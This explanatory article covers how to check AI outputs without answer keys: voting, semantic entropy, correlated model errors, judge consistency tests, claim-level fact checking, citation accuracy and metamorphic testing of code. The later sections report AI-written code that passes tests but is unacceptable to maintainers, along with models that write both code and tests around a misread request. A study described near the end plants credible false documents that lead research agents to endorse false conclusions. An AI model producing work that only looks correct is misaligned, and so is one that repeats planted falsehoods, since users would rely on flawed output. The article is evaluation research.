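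The company with 1,000 code changes can run such a test on a few hundred old ones. The sample should include changes with faults that programmers have since confirmed, and a larger number that experts have examined closely and found to be free of faults. The company can then record each candidate's recall and false-alarm rate. It can calculate the hours per fault from these two rates and the base rate of faults in its current work, which may be much lower than the sample's.

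## Comparing repeated answers and answers from several models

A person without a reference answer can check a model's answer by asking the question again, rewording it, or asking another model. If the answers conflict, either at least one is wrong or the question has several good answers. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on whether the answers are likely to contain the same errors.

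### Majority voting

With several answers, the simplest rule is to take the most common one. If each of *n* answers (*n* odd) is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose each answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. With five answers, all five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and exactly three 30.9%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 15 answers, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If all the answers share the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many answers there are.

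Repeated answers from one model usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a model has learned something false that affects 20% of questions. It gets those right only 10% of the time and the others 85% of the time. It is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 78% of the time, and more answers can't raise this above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that as the number of answers grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting makes a right answer less likely on those questions, lowering the chance from 10% to 1% in this example.

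Voting can work at lower accuracy when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can be the most common one even if it appears less than half the time. If a model gets a calculation right in 40% of attempts and its other attempts are scattered over dozens of wrong numbers, voting will usually select the right number.

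### Semantic entropy

A vote produces an answer but hides how close the result was. Counting is also awkward when the same answer comes in different wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with both problems:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), letting it choose its words partly at random.
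2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes these comparisons.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If *m<sub>c</sub>* of the *M* answers fall in group *c*, the simpler version of the measure is

$$SE=-\sum_{c}\frac{m_c}{M}\ln\frac{m_c}{M}$$

The full version uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which many commercial services don't reveal. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

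Suppose a tenant asks ten times how much notice a landlord must give:

| Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten say two months | 0 |
| Five say two months, five say one month | 0.69 |
| Seven say two months, two say one month, one says six weeks | 0.80 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

The third row has a higher entropy than the second because its answers fall into three groups instead of two, even though its leading answer has more support. Someone who mainly wants to know how dominant the top answer is should also look at its share of the answers.

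Farquhar and colleagues tested the full measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy based on exact wording. The models date from 2023, but the 79% is similar to the 83% that Matta and colleagues got from repeated attempts.

The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. For example, a claim about someone's birthplace is suspect if the new answers name other towns.

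### Stable errors

Asking a model the same question several times is a good way to expose guesses. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. A model that had learned the wrong mutation would name it every time, so the entropy of its answers would be zero.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such stable errors, calling an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further attempts all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, separated right answers from unstable errors 82 to 92% of the time, depending on the model and questions, but from self-consistent errors only 36 to 54% of the time. This failure largely follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't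 vary. In two families of models, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that trend has continued, repeating a question catches a smaller share of the errors in today's models than it did in earlier ones.

A model can be consistently wrong even when it has the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists after confirming that the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for a checker that could read the scientists' profiles.

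*HACK* (2025) looks at cases where a model consistently answers a direct question correctly but gets it wrong when the question is reworded. Rewording a question can therefore reveal an unreliable answer that ten identical requests would not.

Rewording is less useful if the model has misread the question. Suppose a manager asks how many people work at an office, meaning employees, and the model always includes contractors. Ten answers will agree, and a new wording that still says "people" will probably get the same number. Asking the model whom it counted is better.

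### Harmless disagreement

Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one too vague to answer. One question of the second type is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model says Royalists once and Parliamentarians the next time, it is right both times, but its semantic entropy is high.

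One study tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. It scored each measure on how well it picked out wrong answers to set aside, from 0 for random choice to 1 for a perfect ordering. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with a single right answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 when the single-answer questions were mixed with vague ones. All 16 measures did worse on the last two sets than on the single-answer questions alone, so a different formula is unlikely to solve the problem.

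Even questions with a single answer can cause false alarms when the model's answers differ in how specific they are. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a broadcaster's launch date, where some answers gave the year and others the exact day. Their method put these compatible answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

For open-ended work, comparing particular points makes more sense than comparing whole outputs. If the shop owner asks for the order diagram five times, the five layouts will differ, which reveals little. But if three diagrams put payment before packing and two put it after, the owner knows to check which step comes first.

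### How often different models make the same mistake

Asking a second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came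 from different companies. Someone who picks the two best models will therefore tend to get two that make similar mistakes.

The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. For the 60%, Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple choice leaves few wrong answers to choose from. For the 9.6%, Tan and colleagues also included questions that Llama got right, used free-form answers, and required Llama to repeat the error every time. A second model's answer is probably more useful on free-form questions than the 60% suggests.

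Agreement between two models can be much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors than when their errors are independent. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on 40 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 13. They would agree on 653 answers, and only 2% of those would be wrong. If they are instead both wrong on 120 questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, they agree on 792 answers, of which 72, or 9%, are wrong. Checking the answers where they disagree would catch 128 of the first model's 200 errors, a recall of 64%. The second model is still useful, since it separates answers with a 9% chance of error from the rest.

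Larger panels have the same problem. The table gives results from two studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| | Colombian law | Sentence pairs |
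|---|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% | 67.5% |
| Best model | 90.5% | 71.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | about 98% | about 94% |

Majority voting can help someone without an answer key, who can't tell which model is best. In tests by Manrique and colleagues, voting scored almost ten points higher than picking a model at random. Their conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong in this case, although models that failed a question did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the models collectively know the answers.

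Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this above 2.6. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings.

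The panel was more useful for flagging doubtful verdicts than for supplying correct ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Rechecking those 681 pairs would find 90% of the panel's errors, but they make up two thirds of all the pairs.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. By Kohli's formula, those three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models in its mixed committees made different enough errors for voting to help, including when they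 acted as judges. Since the overlap varies so much with the task, the best way to estimate it is to test the models on a small set of similar questions with known answers.

### Ranking models by weighting the judges

Some researchers go further and rank models by agreement alone. In *ReasonerRank*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) build a consensus answer from the models that seem most reliable and use it to refine the ranking. If those models make the same error, a model that answers correctly will lose credit.

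Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from many pairwise comparisons by several judge models. They estimate a quality score *s* for each model and a weight *γ* for each judge at the same time. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

In one experiment, the judges' weights ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If one model scores a point higher than another, a judge with a weight of 3.5 prefers it 97% of the time, and a judge with a weight of 0.05 only 51% of the time. The second judge's verdicts are almost random, so they have little effect on the method's results.

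Xu and colleagues prove that, if this formula is correct and the comparisons cover every combination of judge and models, the estimates approach the true values as comparisons accumulate. They also obtain confidence intervals. In simulations that gave every judge equal weight, the intervals missed the true scores more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

On real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up scored 0.725, with wide confidence intervals, so the method could not reliably distinguish the two models.

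The proof treats the judges' errors as independent once the scores and weights are fixed, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to later work. If most judges favour long answers, the method will rank models partly by length and give a low weight to a judge that ignores length. The verdicts would also fit equally well if the ranking were reversed and every judge preferred worse answers. Xu and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that all the weights are positive, which is sensible but cannot be tested without labels.

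### Testing judges for consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, look for contradictions in a single judge's verdicts. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question twice, with the order swapped the second time. They measure the share of pairs on which the second verdict contradicts the first, and the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

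If the answers have a consistent order of quality, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once. The second measure therefore gives a minimum number of errors without any labels. When all six answers came from the same model and were hard to tell apart, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs. On average, at least 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per question (about 14%) had to be wrong. GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 44% of pairs, and at least 22% of its verdicts had to be wrong. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on only 7% of pairs.

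Consistency does not set a corresponding maximum on a judge's error rate. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and could still be wrong about every pair. In practice, more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, the correlation between the second measure and the error rate on labelled questions was 0.88. These judges ranged from very weak to very strong models, so the result is better evidence that SAGE can identify poor judges than that it can show which of two good ones is better.

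Feng and colleagues also had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced how often the judge contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped by 16%. The rubric may have made the judge more accurate, or it may only have made the judge apply the same criteria more consistently. People contradicted one another on 33% of the hard pairs, but different people saw each order, so that figure measures disagreement between people and can't be compared with a model's consistency.

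### Challenging a judge without labels

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests whether a judge can back up its verdicts. The No-Data Algorithm needs a rubric and verdicts of the yes-or-no kind. For each item, it works as follows:

1. The judge produces a similar item that should get the same verdict.
2. A verifier, which may be another program or model, picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the new item meet the same individual criteria as parts of the original. The other checks whether the two items get the same results on the whole rubric.
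3. The judge repeats this for *r* rounds, and a single failure counts against it.

A judge that doesn't know the right verdict might prepare an item that passes one challenge but not both. de Wynter proves that such a judge passes all *r* rounds with probability (1/4)<sup>*r*</sup>, or about 1.6% for three rounds. The proof assumes that the correct verdict follows entirely from the rubric and that the verifier applies the criteria correctly.

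In a realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged a chatbot's answers in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and almost no labelled data. It passed the challenges on about 87% of items. On a version with a nearly unrelated rubric that it could not apply, it passed on about 1%, so the algorithm detected that the judge could not do the task.

Passing was much weaker evidence that a verdict was right. In one run the judge passed on 86% of items, but only 77% of the final verdicts matched those of native speakers, so at least 9% of items passed with a verdict that differed from the speakers'. GPT-4.1 was both judge and verifier, with different prompts, so a misunderstanding of West Frisian grammar could affect both roles. De Wynter had also used labelled examples to choose the prompts, which someone without labels could not do.

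## Checking claims against sources

Checking a model's answers against an outside source can sometimes expose an error that all of them share, which comparing the answers with each other can't do. For a long factual report, this usually means splitting the text into separate claims and looking for evidence on each. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces the method to FActScore, a 2023 system that split biographies into short facts and reported the share that were supported. SAFE followed in 2024 and also tried to account for missing facts.

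### One paragraph, step by step

1. Split the text into claims that each state one thing, and reword each claim so that it makes sense by itself. "It opened in March 2019" has to name what opened.
2. Set aside anything that evidence can't settle, such as opinions and invented examples.
3. Look for evidence. The checker that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, use for the most important claims opens the cited page first, then runs a limited search if it needs more.
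4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. A page that won't open leaves it unsettled.
5. Count each kind of verdict.

Suppose a report on a city's bicycle-hire scheme contains this paragraph: "In 2025 the scheme had 4,200 bicycles, not counting electric ones. It opened in March 2019. A day pass costs £6. Halden Cycles runs the scheme, which is a model for other cities." The checker sets aside the last remark as an opinion, which leaves four claims:

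| Claim | Cited page | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme had 4,200 non-electric bicycles in 2025 | Operator's annual report | The same figure | Supported |
| The scheme opened in March 2019 | City council website | An opening date of May 2019 | Contradicted |
| A day pass costs £6 | None | The same price on the operator's current price list | Supported by another page |
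| Halden Cycles runs the scheme | News article from 2023 | The same company | Supported |

A checker that looks only at citations would skip the price of a day pass and approve two of the three cited claims, or 67%. One that also searches for evidence would find support for three of the four, or 75%. But if another company took over the scheme in 2024, the claim about Halden Cycles is out of date, and only half the claims are true. A checker that stops at the 2023 article won't discover this.

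### Mistakes in splitting, and missing facts

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. If the splitter shortens this to "France has 64.5 million people", a checker may find a higher figure that includes the overseas departments and reject a correct claim. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year is enough to make the entire claim count as false.

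TriQua keeps the main claim together with its conditions but scores each part separately. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 points out of 100, compared with 9.0 for a method that keeps such claims whole. The improvement is small but might be larger on reports with more complicated claims.

The model that splits the text into claims may also correct it. If a report gives the wrong year and the splitter writes the right one, the checker will approve a claim that the report never made. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this happened mainly when the instructions allowed corrections. With neutral instructions, it affected only 0.2 to 0.5% of claims.

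*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as a claim can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypothetical cases. But a checker who sets aside too much misses errors. For example, nobody can yet confirm a forecast of sales in 2030, but a checker can confirm whether the analyst named in the report made it.

Checking the claims in a report doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. FActScore measured only the share of claims that were supported, so a short, cautious answer could score well. SAFE therefore sets a target number of facts, *K*. If *S* claims are supported and they make up a share *P* of all the claims, the score is

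$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

With a target of 40 supported claims, a report with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.40, while a report with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 0.89. But someone has to choose the target, and a report can reach it with trivial facts.

Wang and colleagues' *LiveResearchBench* instead uses a checklist for each task, which GPT-5 drafts and experts review. One item for a market report is whether it gives the market size for both 2024 and 2025. Such a checklist can expose a missing figure but not a wrong one, and it won't reveal an omission that GPT-5 and the experts also overlooked.

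### How often citations support the text

Some cited pages don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents (systems that search the web in many steps and write a report). Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the links did not open, and 3 to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The pages with no copy probably never existed, though a few may have, since the archive is incomplete. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1%, but the tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20%.

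Even if a link works, the page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading models, 94 to 100% of links worked and 81 to 96% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

These support figures are based on a strict standard. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge model's verdict was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also treated each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, though it may have been intended for only some of them.

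More searching made the citations less accurate. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

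A single report can contain dozens of bad citations. In *LiveResearchBench*, GPT-5's market analyses averaged 43.8 citations that did not support their claims, plus about 21 broken or irrelevant links. A claim with five citations could add five errors to this count, so the number of unsupported claims may be lower. Reports also left many factual claims uncited. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 31 out of 100 for attaching sources to its factual claims, and a checker that looks only at citations would miss the uncited ones.

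*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes two errors that need different corrections. One report gave February 2024 as the date the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon, but the cited government page gave 3 November, so the date needed correcting. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed, so it needed a new source.

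These studies mostly tested models from 2025 and early 2026, but newer models also exaggerate what their sources contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems papers related to research questions and examined the systems' claims that a paper had studied nearly the same question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims (68%), though the confidence interval is wide (38 to 100%). The systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

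All of these rates depend on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. Both found the most unsupported claims in finance. As with benchmark scores, the ranking of topics may be more reliable than the percentages.

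### Checking facts as well as citations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, tried to measure whether both cited and uncited claims were correct. They collected 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial research systems, between August and November 2025. A checking agent built on GPT-5-mini divided each report into parts and picked out statements with checkable details, such as numbers, dates and names. Like the checker in *DeepFact*, it then searched for its own evidence. It labelled each statement right if the evidence supported it, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there wasn't enough evidence.

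| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek Deep Research | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

Manus had the highest share of right statements among the nine systems, and Perplexity had the lowest. Every system had more unknown statements than wrong ones. If the agent's labels are correct, between 59% and 85% of Perplexity's statements were true, depending on how many of the unknown ones were true. Gemini and DeepSeek had nearly the same share of right statements, but Gemini's reports contained about 67 right statements each, compared with about 19 for DeepSeek's.

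The evidence that the labels are correct is limited. Four experts checked 80 statements and agreed with the agent on 73%, counting wrong and unknown as the same verdict. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them. This suggests that the agent often found evidence the experts had missed, but nobody rechecked the statements where the agent and the experts had agreed. As in the physics audits, reviewing only the disagreements can make a checker look more accurate than it is.

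The 59 to 82% range for right statements isn't directly comparable with the 39 to 77% range for supported citations, because the studies used different systems and measured different things. For example, the claim about Synopsys would count as right in *DeepResearchEval* but as a failed citation in *Cited but Not Verified*.

### What a judge model needs to see

Judge models often check text without seeing the sources it is based on. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, someone asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

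The study tested three judge models on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets. Human labels recorded whether a source document supported each claim. Each model judged every claim with and without the document, using the same instructions. Balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and rose to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but their accuracy without the document was almost the same.

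Even a capable judge with broad factual knowledge can't check whether a claim matches a document it hasn't seen. Web access, which these judges lacked, would help only if the document were public.

Giving a judge the source document can help mainly by reducing false alarms. On sentences from news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

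The judge needs relevant evidence, but not much of it. In tests on answers to questions, an unrelated document of the same length increased the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the right document reduced it to 7.5. Showing the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of its recall and slightly increased false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every alarm reduced false alarms by about a seventh, with almost no loss of recall.

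The recall figures are less certain than the results on the 1,100 claims because they depend on another model deciding whether the judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. Under a stricter matching rule, seeing the source didn't help the judge find more errors. The results also matched only 32 of the 81 predictions the study tested, though 50 went in the expected direction. The large gain from showing the judge the source document is therefore better established than the exact amount of text the judge needs.

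Automatically revising an answer to address complaints from a judge that hasn't seen the original instructions can make the answer worse. In one experiment, models that did this saw the share of requirements their answers met fall from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any complaints raised the share to 87%.

### Supported and true

A citation can match its source and still be a poor reason to believe a claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models on whether the sentence matched the source and whether that type of source suited the question. Of these citations, 30.6% misrepresented the source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 usually chose suitable sources but misrepresented them 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources,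 but 30.1% were unsuitable.

The two kinds of failure were roughly independent, so only about half the citations passed both checks. Seo and colleagues judged suitability by the type of publication, which may underrate an expert's blog and overrate a mistaken official page. They could also retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research agents handle false sources that look credible. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it, such as a paper attributed to a respected institution. Adding one such document to the material the agents could search raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, averaged over the systems tested. Because every test deliberately included a relevant false document, this figure does not measure how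 often ordinary reports are wrong.

A claim based on one of these documents would pass a citation check. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check the finished reports claim by claim, using the same searchable material, including the false document. This reduced false conclusions but did not eliminate them. Evidence against these conclusions was available, since Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as false.

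Suppose a checker marks 100 claims as supported, but the cited pages support only 92 of them. If the pages are wrong about five of those 92, 87 claims are both supported and true. A better checker could catch the eight mistaken verdicts, but it would still approve the five false claims. Finding those requires a source that is more reliable, more recent, or has independent information. Three news articles that repeat the same press release don't independently confirm it.

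Lack of support doesn't prove a claim false either, as the Synopsys example shows. The value of a "supported" verdict depends on the task. If someone asked for a faithful summary of an article, the article is the right standard, even where it is mistaken. If they asked who runs the bicycle scheme today, an accurate citation to a 2023 article doesn't settle the question.

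## Checking by running, by known properties and by proof

A computer program is easier to check than a report in one way, because anyone can run it and see what it does. But the tester may not know the correct output. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling a right result from a wrong one. Without an oracle, they can still check whether a result has properties that every right result must have, whether the results for related inputs are consistent with each other, and whether a separately written program gives the same result.

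### Testing a route finder

Suppose a delivery company asks a model for a program that finds the shortest route between any two junctions on its map. The map has 5,000 junctions, every road is two-way, and nobody knows any of the shortest routes.

The company can first check the routes themselves. The roads must exist and join up, and their lengths must add up to the stated total. This shows that a route is possible, but a shorter one may exist. Three more tests help with that:

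1. Reverse the journey. The shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A.
2. Add a road to the map. The shortest route may become shorter or stay the same, but it can't become longer, because the old route is still there.
3. Make some small maps and compare the program's answers with a brute-force search, which lists every route and picks the shortest.

The first two are metamorphic tests, which compare the answers to related inputs, so the tester doesn't have to know the correct answer to either. If the program finds an 11 km route from A to B but a 12 km route from B to A, the second answer is wrong, because a driver could follow the first route backwards.

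Brute force gives right answers, but only for small maps. If eight junctions are all joined to one another, 1,957 routes connect any two of them without visiting a junction twice. With 20 junctions, there are about 17 quadrillion such routes.

A program can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose that, to save time, the model wrote the program to consider only routes with at most 50 stretches of road. It still passes because a route has the same number of stretches in both directions, an extra road only adds to the routes the program considers, and no shortest route on an eight-junction map has more than seven stretches. But on the full map, the program misses every shortest route with more than 50 stretches, and may instead return a longer route along a ring road that looks reasonable.

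Another metamorphic test can catch this. The shortest route from A to C can't be longer than the route from A to B plus the route from B to C. If the program gives 6 km and 5 km for the two parts but 14 km for the whole journey, the 14 km is wrong. The table shows how four faulty programs would do. It leaves out the check on the routes themselves, which would catch the first fault immediately.

| Fault | Reversed journey | Extra road | Small maps | Journey through B |
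|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 km | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always takes the road that points most directly at the destination | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Considers at most 50 stretches of road | Passes | Passes | Passes | Can fail |
| Finds the shortest route when the company wanted the quickest | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Running many random tests takes little compute. If a fault makes a test fail on at least 1% of journeys, 300 random journeys have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. But reversing even a million journeys would never expose the limit of 50 stretches, so adding a different kind of test is often more useful than repeating the same one.

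The company could also compare the program with an independently written one on the full map. If the same model writes both, they may share a mistake, just as models often give the same wrong answer to a question. It is safer to compare with an established program. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for AI agents. The agent has to rewrite part of NetworkX, a widely used library for analysing networks, to run at least 5,000 times faster. A hidden test then compares the new program's results with the original's on many kinds of network, including empty ones. The original's results count as correct except where NetworkX has a bug.

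Some of these methods also work on ordinary documents. In a market report, regional sales should add up to the national total, market shares shouldn't exceed 100%, and a growth rate should match the figures for the two years. If a check fails, at least one number is wrong. But a report with invented figures can pass all of these checks if the figures are consistent with each other.

### How often maintainers reject code that passes its tests

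The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge, or add to the project, and their decisions show how much automated tests leave out. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the human authors' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

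Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still didn't do its main job properly, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. Four changes are too few for a reliable rate, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged them.

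METR's larger comparison in 2026 dealt with both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

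Some changes were rejected for style, but others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result is good evidence that code can pass tests and still be unacceptable, but weak evidence about how often this happens with current models.

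*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark built on maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these requirements scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score. On the harder second version, from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These figures are not merge rates, because the score also depends on less important criteria and the tasks are deliberately difficult. Cognition, which runs the benchmark, also sells a coding agent.

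The second version looks for incomplete repairs, among other faults. For example, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A test written for the request passes once the first part works, even if the similar part is still broken.

More tests would catch that fault, but not a misunderstanding of what the project needs. Lamb (2026) reviews changes to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he writes that he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves one nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. If a model misunderstands the request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass them.

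### Fixed rules beside a judge model

A judge model can look for faults that tests miss, but it may approve code that fails as soon as someone runs it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under steady use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1. Running the program under load and watching its memory would have revealed the fault.

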